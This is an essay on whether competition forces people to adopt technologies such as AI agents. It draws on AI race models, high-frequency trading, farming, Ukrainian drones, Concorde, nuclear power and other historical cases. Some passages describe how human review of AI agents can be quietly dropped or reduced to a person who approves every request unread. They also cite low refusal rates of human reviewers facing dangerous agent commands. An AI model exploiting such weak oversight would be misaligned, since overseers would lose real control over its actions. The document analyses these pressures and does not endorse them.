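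Neither study measures what the disappearance of AI agents would be worth to people. An experiment could do so by recruiting everyone in several small markets, such as the sellers of one type of product on a shopping site or the students at one university who apply for the same internships. Participants would say how much money they would need to give up their agent for a month while their rivals kept theirs. They would then choose between a month without agents for the whole market and a month as usual. People without agents would answer the second question too. The researchers would have to carry out the shutdown in some randomly chosen markets, so that participants believed it could happen and the researchers could measure its effects on sales or job offers. They would ask everything twice, once about an agent that needs approval for each step and once about an agent that doesn't, to learn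 whether people feel trapped into using AI at all or only into leaving it unsupervised.

### Races to build the technology

Developers also compete with each other, which can affect how carefully they work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

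Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s*·*e*. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the chance of disaster is higher by *ε*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

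*s*·*e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When teams know their own ability but not their rivals', the able teams can be careful, while the weak ones take risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team is only as careful as it can be while staying ahead. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the case *μ* = 1, in which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as rising from the lowest ability to the highest.

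| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any ability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with hostility between teams, and in this case it also rises with the number of teams. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and hostility of 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

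*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the result about information. States that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart in the race and compete less, so openness can reduce the danger as well as increase it.

A more basic limit is that no team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can stay out of the race. The model is about how careless the winner will be, given that someone builds the AI.

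### Models in which players can stop

Later models drop that assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Firms that start level also cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown in that case. The racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. In a summary of recent models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that high risk rules out perpetual racing, while hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

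*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a simplified example, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both countries. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning. If one races, there is a 15% chance of disaster, and if disaster is avoided, the racing country has a 70% chance of winning. Pausing is worth 1 − 0.5*W*, and racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.3*W*).

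When the loser gives up half of what the winner gets (*W* = 0.5), pausing is worth 0.75 and racing 0.72, so neither country wants to start racing. When the loser gives up nine-tenths, pausing is worth 0.55 and racing 0.62, so both race. The pause is fragile even in the first case, because if one country races anyway and a second racer adds no further danger, the other raises its expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.64 by joining in. The accounting firms that don't want to go first but would follow are in the same situation.

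Competition may also leave weaker players behind without forcing them to act. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Do the conditions hold for AI agents?

Agents are a trap only if their benefits come largely at rivals' expense. An agent that does a firm's accounts more cheaply could spread without a trap, because it would be worth buying even if the firm had no rivals. Benefits more often come at rivals' expense when people compete for something fixed, such as a job vacancy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests bargaining as another case. People can often get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and they could set an AI agent's eagerness almost as they liked. If both sides chose stubborn agents, the agents might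 turn down deals that would have suited everyone.

Harm can also fall on everyone without any rivalry. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) models a world in which AI gets worse as developers train it on the output of earlier AI, although each person still gains by using it. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the shared loss is people's ability to check the work they delegate. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither measures the size of the loss.

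For competition to spread something unwanted, people who hold back must also lose when others adopt it, but sometimes they gain. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that when one person delegated to an AI agent, the others did as well or better. Participants still delegated less than would have been best for the group, partly because they disliked giving up control. Suppose delegating makes a person 1 point worse off, through discomfort, and the other side 3 points better off. If two people both delegated, each would be 2 points better off, but neither has a reason to delegate because the benefit goes to the other. Where agents work like this, competition will lead to fewer of them than people would like.

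For autonomy, the choice is often between a supervised agent and an unsupervised one. Two firms that review their agents' work are in a trap only if either could win business by dropping the review, but both would be worse off if both dropped it. Dropping the review is likely to win business where speed decides who gets the sale, and less likely to where clients pay for someone to answer for mistakes. Whether both firms end up worse off depends on how much the review was achieving. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and firms with reviewers like that would lose little if they both stopped reviewing.

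Finally, the firms must be unable to keep an agreement to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would last, but in their model the firms decide only once, while real firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two accounting firms agree not to adopt agents, and that each will adopt them for good if it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats gains €3 million a year until its rival finds out, and loses €2 million a year after that. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, cheating pays only if it stays secret for about five years. A firm that values next year's profit at half of this year's, perhaps because it may not survive another year, will cheat even if its rival notices after one year.

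Some promises are easier to break in secret than others. A firm can't hide for long that it has replaced its accountants with agents, but it can break a promise to review its agents' work without any outsider noticing. It can even keep a person in place who approves every request without reading it.

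## Where has competition forced a technology on its adopters?

The two accounting firms in the earlier example were invented, but stock traders, farmers and armies have faced similar choices. Their history shows how much they lost by holding back, and whether they disliked the technology itself or only what happened once everyone had it.

### High-frequency trading

Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most financial trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and the fastest programs react within millionths of a second, so nobody approves their trades individually.

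Much of the competition is over prices that are briefly out of date. Suppose a firm offers shares at $50.00 on one exchange, and the price on another jumps to $50.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to buy at the old price. If one of them buys before the firm cancels, that trader makes two cents a share at the firm's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the race for speed on the design of exchanges. An exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm learns of a price change at the same instant and has identical equipment, one firm's order is processed first, and that firm makes the profit. A small gain in speed is therefore worth paying for, however fast everyone already is.

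Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also used the London Stock Exchange's records of failed orders, for nine weeks in 2015. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but the paper estimates that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

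Investors pay for these races because firms that post offers expect to lose some of them, and so leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17%. The racers also spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and custom chips, and much of that spending only changes who gets the money.

Competition forced extreme speed on firms that wanted to win races over outdated prices, but not on everyone who wanted to trade. A firm that makes its money by trading against outdated prices earns nothing if it always comes second, but a slow firm that posts offers can survive. If six equally fast firms race over an offer that one of them posted, that firm cancels in time once in six races on average. A slow firm never cancels in time, but in Aquilina and colleagues' model it can break even by setting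 prices that cover the loss. The data are consistent with this, since the six most active firms won 82% of races, but other firms had posted 58% of the offers, by value, that race winners traded against.

In about a decade, trading firms went from measuring their speed in milliseconds to microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* describes a dispute over an advantage of at most 6.4 nanoseconds, in which light travels about two metres. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleged that rivals on the German exchange Eurex were sending the start of an order before the news that would trigger it had arrived. Eurex said the technique complied with its rules. It tightened its limits on network traffic from April 2026 but denied that this was a ban.

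Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a way out. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived so late in that interval that the firm could still react and its rivals could not. For news arriving at a random time, the chance of that is one in 10,000.

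Large exchanges have not adopted batch auctions, and *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) offers an explanation. Exchanges sell speed, in the form of fast data feeds and the right to place computers beside their own. The paper estimates that the three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from this in 2015, while trading fees averaged a hundredth of a cent per share. In its model, an exchange that was the only one to switch to batch auctions would attract traders and profit. But if others copied it, all of them would lose the income from speed and compete their trading fees away. The exchanges therefore do best if none switches. Unlike traders, they can sustain mutual restraint, which keeps the race for speed going.

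One smaller exchange, IEX, offers a partial escape. It sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the main data centres in New Jersey, so IEX often has time to update old prices before a fast trader can exploit them. US regulators approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016, but IEX's *Closing Time* (2026) puts its market share at only around 4%. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, went to court to stop IEX from using the same approach for options. Citadel lost in May 2026, in a ruling that Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

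Citadel Securities also disputes that batch auctions would help. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its batch auctions with continuous trading in March 2020, and The TRADE's *Continuous trading offers investors better outcomes than auctions, finds Citadel Securities* reports that the firm found better prices and more trading afterwards. The firm has an interest in the answer, though, and Taiwan's auctions had lasted at least five seconds, about 50 times as long as those Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested.

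Few people in these disputes object to automated trading itself. Aquilina and colleagues credit the move from human to electronic markets with clearly lowering the cost of trading, and both batch auctions and IEX's delay leave programs in charge of individual trades. Critics object to the competition over the last few microseconds of speed, and at least one firm that spends money on that speed has fought to keep it valuable.

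### The farm treadmill

In 1958, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar process in farming, which he called a treadmill. Plant breeders and engineers kept offering farmers ways to grow more at lower cost, such as hybrid maize and tractors. According to a summary of his account on Weltagrarbericht, the website of an international assessment of agriculture, early adopters make a windfall because prices have not yet fallen. As others follow, production rises and prices drop. Farmers who kept the old methods now earn less for the same work, so they have to adopt too or give up farming.

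Suppose a farm spends $9,000 to grow 100 tonnes of maize and sells it for $100 a tonne, making a profit of $1,000. A new seed adds $500 to the cost and raises the crop to 125 tonnes. The first farmer to plant it makes $3,000. Once everyone plants it, the extra maize pushes the price down to, say, $80 a tonne. Adopters then make $500, half of what they made before, while a farmer who still uses the old seed loses $1,000. No single farm is large enough to keep the price up by refusing the new seed.

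If the price fell only to $90, the adopters would make $1,750 and come out ahead. They end up worse off only if it drops below $84, which is more likely when demand for food grows slowly. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) attributes the long decline in farm prices to supply growing faster than demand. Teigen writes in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, that farm income fell along with prices.

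Farmers who stayed in business did well over the twentieth century as a whole. According to Gardner's *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (2006), US agriculture came to produce seven times as much as in 1900 with a third of the labour, or about 21 times as much per worker. Real consumer prices for farm products fell by half. Far fewer farms were left by 2000, but they had much higher incomes and wealth than in the supposed golden age of farming, even relative to other Americans. The income and wealth figures leave out families who had given up farming, so they can't show whether the typical farmer of 1900 or 1950 gained from the technology.

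Farmers adopted some technologies faster than others. Hybrid maize is the classic example of rapid spread. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found that nearly all the farmers they studied in two Iowa communities had adopted it by 1941, about 13 years after it became available. Tractors took longer. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) finds that they spread fast in the few kinds of work they first suited, and more widely only after engineers made them more versatile. Cheap labour also kept horses competitive until wages rose in the 1940s. Farmers faced competition throughout, but it gave them little reason to buy a machine that did not yet suit their work or save them money.

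Governments tried to soften the effects. IATP, an American advocacy group for farmers that favours limiting supply to keep prices above the cost of production, argues that the United States instead came to compensate farmers for low prices. It says farmers passed most of the money on to the makers of seed, fertiliser and machinery in pursuit of still larger harvests. If so, the payments helped farmers stay on the treadmill without slowing it. Teigen notes that farm programmes that politicians had presented as temporary had already lasted more than half a century. Many farmers escaped the treadmill only by leaving farming, some because they could no longer earn a living and some because other jobs paid better.

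Farmers almost certainly wanted better seed. Early adopters sought it out, and even in the example above, each farmer is better off planting it whatever the others do. They disliked the low crop prices that followed. Some might have preferred that nobody had the seed, but then their customers would have paid more for food.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year. Many are small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching live video. Both armies jam the radio links between pilots and drones, and The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that jamming has made thousands of drones crash early. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is therefore worth much more than one that can't.

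The usual solution is terminal guidance. The pilot selects a target while the video still works, and software on the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it, even if the signal fails. Kyiv Independent compares the technique to the focus tracking in ordinary digital cameras. Some long-range drones also navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

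Without such software, pilots can miss the target altogether. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that he could not have reached it without the extra guidance. But Hunder reports in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that the software often still needs improvement and that results depend on battlefield conditions. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the pilot in control but limits how far the drone can go.

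Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that Russian developers were starting serial production of a drone that homes in on targets its operator has chosen. Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting in Ukraine's short-range drones to 2025 and in its longer-range strike drones to 2026. In a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026), Maria Varenikova writes that Ukrainian interceptors have also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025.

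These systems have spread within about two years, but they leave most decisions to people, as the table shows.

| Stage of an attack | Who or what usually does it |
|---|---|
| Launch | People. Interceptors that take off automatically when radar detects an attack are still only a possibility. |
| Navigation | A pilot, or software in some long-range drones |
| Finding targets | People, sometimes with software that recognises vehicles or soldiers |
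| Decision to strike | A person, according to Ukraine's stated policy |
| Final approach | Software, in drones that have it |

In the attacks described in Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), the final approach covers the last several hundred metres. It lasts seconds, or at most a few minutes, so very little work happens between human decisions. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard uses the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

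Both armies are still under pressure to automate further. Interceptor crews have little time to find an incoming drone, so an automatic launch would help them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance systems, hopes that full autonomy could multiply the force of Ukraine's short-range drones by 100. Ukraine's requirement that a person decide each strike has put it at little disadvantage so far, because terminal guidance works well when a person chooses the target. The requirement would be harder to keep if Russia began winning battles with drones that chose their own targets.

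Ukrainian soldiers may wish that neither side had attack drones, but drone pilots want guidance that works despite jamming. People object most to a machine deciding whom to kill, and that is also the capability with the least evidence of regular use. The war therefore shows that competition can quickly spread a limited form of autonomy that its users like, but not yet that it will make an army accept a form it would rather avoid.

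### A supplier that refused

Military demand has also put pressure on a maker of general-purpose AI. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the department rejected any limits set by a private contractor. After the talks broke down, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect barred the company from government contracts.

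Anthropic sued. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as Fortune (2026) reports. Lin found that the Pentagon had acted to retaliate for Anthropic's criticism of the government, not because it had evidence that the company could sabotage its model, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

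The ruling left in place a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law, and an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend those restrictions while it considered the case. After Lin's decision, a senior official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, points out that the decision doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By June, the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems.

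None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of weapons. It may have wanted only to stop a supplier from deciding what it could do. The main penalty came from a customer, not from rivals with a better product. Competition mattered because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If they accept the terms that Anthropic refused, the refusal will have changed the Pentagon's supplier without limiting how it may use AI.

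Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons may not be permanent. It has argued that current models are not reliable enough for them, and better models would weaken that argument.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of an army giving up a superior weapon comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543. Japanese craftsmen copied and improved them, for instance by adding a cover that let soldiers fire in the rain, and by 1575 soldiers with guns had beaten soldiers with swords in battle. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese gave up firearms for more than 200 years after 1637.

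Perrin's explanation was partly that people disliked guns. As Kirkus Reviews summarises it, guns killed more people, faster, and made those who fought with them seem smaller. A skilled swordsman could lose to a peasant with a few weeks' training. But Perrin noted that Europeans felt similarly about guns, and their resistance failed.

The difference may be that going without guns was more dangerous in Europe than in Japan. Europe's states kept fighting one another, so a ruler without guns risked defeat. The Tokugawa family, which ruled Japan from 1603, had ended a long period of civil war and restricted contact with foreigners. It faced no serious military rival at home or abroad, so it could let its weapons fall behind at little risk. *A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, raised much the same objection to Perrin's claim that people can control technology. It doubted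 that a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove that claim.

Historians also dispute that Japan gave up guns at all. Enomoto, who studies the history of Japanese gun control, writes that English-language accounts rely heavily on Perrin's book, while Japanese historians have severely criticised or dismissed it. Guns were common in Tokugawa villages. For much of the period, farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged crops, and the authorities regulated who could have them. From the 1840s, as fear of masterless samurai and other armed men grew, villagers again came to see guns as weapons against people.

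So Japan gave up less than Perrin claimed, and much of what it did give up may not have required restraint, because a lord with no war to fight gained little from better muskets. A farmer troubled by wild boar still had a good reason to keep an old one. The rulers probably objected less to guns than to the wrong people having them.

Japan's escape from military competition ended in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that the country open its ports. The government and regional lords began buying modern Western weapons, and armies with rifles and artillery fought the civil war of 1868–69. In 1876, the new government banned most samurai from wearing their swords in public.

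## Which feasible technologies stalled, and what stopped them?

Japan's rulers could restrict guns because they had no rival to fear, but technologies have also stalled amid plenty of competition. Whether these cases support the forecast that AI agents will stay rare depends on why each technology stalled. Demand was the limit if too few people would pay the price, but not if a regulator kept the product from willing buyers.

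### Supersonic airliners

Concorde, a British and French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, roughly half the usual time. In the 1960s airlines took out options on more than 70 of the planes, but nearly all of them later withdrew, as the options allowed. Pan Am and TWA, two of the most important customers, withdrew in 1973. Only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned at the time, bought Concorde, and between them they flew 14 aircraft.

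Concorde's main problem was cost. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which carried about four times as many people, and the price of oil rose sharply in 1973–74. British Airways later made an operating profit, mostly on the New York route, by charging more than a first-class fare. Few other routes had enough passengers willing to pay that much, and early services to Bahrain, Caracas and Rio de Janeiro did not last.

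The British and French governments never recovered what they spent developing Concorde. In 1962 they expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, but it cost more than £1 billion. Spread over 14 aircraft, £1 billion is about £71 million each, not counting the cost of building them, compared with £5 million each for 200 aircraft.

Noise also kept the market small. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom on the ground, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. This ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, so the ban accounted for some of the missing demand. The American supersonic airliner project had already ended in 1971, when Congress stopped funding it, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months.

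No airline has flown a supersonic aircraft since 2003. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the American ban, and the US company Boom is developing a new airliner, so the stall may end. Concorde is the case here that comes closest to what sceptics expect of AI agents. It worked, and some customers loved it, but most travellers preferred slower, cheaper flights. The comparison is weaker on price, because computing has become cheaper much faster than flying has.

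### Solar geoengineering

Other stalls look more like restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three such cases in detail. Because the project looks specifically for restraint, its cases can show how restraint works but not how common it is.

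One stalled technology is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Heninger estimates in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and by mid-century could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in climate damage. He also allows for up to about $100 billion a year in indirect costs, such as weaker output from solar panels.

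Opponents stopped geoengineering at the research stage. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Outdoor experiments proved harder to start. Between 2010 and 2023, researchers tried twice to release particles into the upper atmosphere and failed both times. Most climate scientists oppose such tests, government funders tend to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaign against each proposal. Without experiments, nobody has measured the technology's effects and risks, so governments hesitate to use it. In mid-2025 researchers were still relying on climate models, which give uncertain estimates of much that an experiment could measure.

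Heninger considers this lack of testing the most effective argument against geoengineering today. People also argue that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, or that it needs a world authority to prevent conflict. He doubts that these two arguments explain the stall, since current efforts to cut emissions are far from rational and large countries often act alone when international law is unclear.

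The benefit of geoengineering is disputed. Heninger thinks it is much less risky than letting climate change continue. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that more than 40 experts have warned that it is extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. If they are right, the world has given up very little by not pursuing it. The stall is worldwide. One prestigious scientist was enough to end the taboo on papers about geoengineering, but resistance to experiments has continued long after that.

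### Nuclear power

Nuclear power stalled in some countries while others embraced it. Heninger compares four of these countries in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), a companion to another study with the same main title.

| Country | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate. | About 70% of electricity |
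| United States | Safety rules became stricter and kept changing, which made new plants far more expensive. | About 20% of electricity, nearly all from reactors begun by 1978 |
| Germany | The government decided on a phase-out after the Fukushima accident of 2011. | Last plants closed in April 2023 |
| Italy | Voters took the anti-nuclear side in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. | All four plants closed by 1990 |

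In the United States, protesters stopped a nuclear plant near San Francisco in the early 1960s, and local campaigns grew into national organisations. The organisations never won a national ban, but the regulator's rules had almost the same effect. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this result or the regulator simply had no reason to care whether plants were built.

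To estimate what Americans gave up, he supposes that better rules would bring construction costs down to South Korea's level, about a quarter of America's. Construction makes up around 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to

$150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60.

Heninger treats nuclear power as about $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of US electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution.

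These figures depend heavily on the comparison with coal. Replacing natural gas would save almost no money, though it would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. In 2020 the financial firm Lazard, one of Heninger's sources, estimated the cost of new wind power at $26 to $54 per megawatt-hour and of large solar plants at $29 to $42. Both are cheaper than his improved reactors, although wind and solar don't supply power all the time. Regulation may have stopped American reactors in 1980, but cheaper competitors might have stopped them anyway by 2020.

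The German case is clearer because the nuclear plants already existed. Heninger cites a study that found that closing half of them raised operating costs and climate damage by a total of about $3.4 billion a year and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

The American stall in nuclear power may be ending after more than 40 years. *New Nuclear Responsibility*, by Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, attributes a surge of interest to technology companies that need electricity for AI, but notes that delays and cost overruns have dashed such hopes before. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which is critical of the trend, says regulators face unprecedented pressure to reconsider established rules because AI companies call their need urgent. A few large buyers who want the electricity for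 themselves may change rules that survived decades of arguments about the public good.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose, for instance to find out whether a vaccine protects them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease, so the trial takes longer and needs many more participants.

Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using them cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that found they would have led to approval one to eight months earlier, saving 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each death means ten years of life lost, that is 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, which roughly agrees with AI Impacts'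 estimate. Earlier approval would have helped only if factories could also have delivered doses earlier.

Heninger blames the delay mainly on the incentives of institutional review boards, the committees that must approve most medical research on people in the United States. If a volunteer dies, the board that approved the trial gets the blame. If a delay costs thousands of lives, hardly anyone blames the board. Suppose a trial has a probability *p* of killing a volunteer, in which case the board suffers blame *B*, and that a successful trial earns it credit *g*. A board that cared only about its reputation would approve the trial when

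(1 − *p*)·*g* > *p*·*B*.

If *g* is close to zero, the board will refuse almost any trial that carries a risk. The number of lives the trial could save makes no difference, because it isn't in the formula.

Real boards are less extreme. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* says such trials are standard in testing vaccines for diseases such as malaria and dengue, and were indispensable to one recent malaria vaccine. Doctors can usually cure malaria, but in early 2020 they had no reliable treatment for COVID-19, so a cautious board had better reasons to refuse a COVID-19 trial.

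The stall was therefore partial, but for COVID-19 it ended too late to matter. British researchers infected their first volunteers about a year into the pandemic, when several vaccines were already in use.

### Who would have collected the gains?

These sums would tempt almost anyone, but it isn't clear that anyone in a position to act could have collected the money. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It doesn't know whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

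| Technology | Estimated gain to society | What those able to act might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A large country might gain about $10 billion a year. An oil company would gain little and could lose customers in a backlash. A coastal city could protect itself more cheaply with levees. |
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity if it replaced coal, plus cleaner air and less warming | Power companies might keep some of the savings on electricity, but nobody pays them for cleaner air. |
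| COVID-19 challenge trials | $1–10 trillion | Vaccine makers would have sold doses earlier, but perhaps not many more of them. |

A vaccine maker that could sell as many doses two months later gave up little by waiting, so it needed little restraint. It still had some incentive to move faster, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and shorter trials would save them money. Governments are a better example of restraint, because securing benefits such as public health is part of their job. Germany's government knowingly closed working reactors that had benefited its citizens.

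Firms that wanted to go ahead also risked more than a fine. Rules work much better when people would be shocked to see someone break them. AI Impacts thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company.

AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A firm that replaces a clerk with a cheaper agent, for example, keeps the savings itself. A commenter on the forum post *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that politicians will also find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power, because developers can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later.

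### Why airliners still have two pilots

Autonomy has stalled in passenger aviation. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands just above the controls. But European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats, and American airlines must also fly with at least two pilots.

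Aircraft makers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators, and concluded that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated.

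They found several gaps. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had fallen ill, and existing sensors are worse than people at recognising subtle cases. Someone who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots take a break every little over two hours on average.

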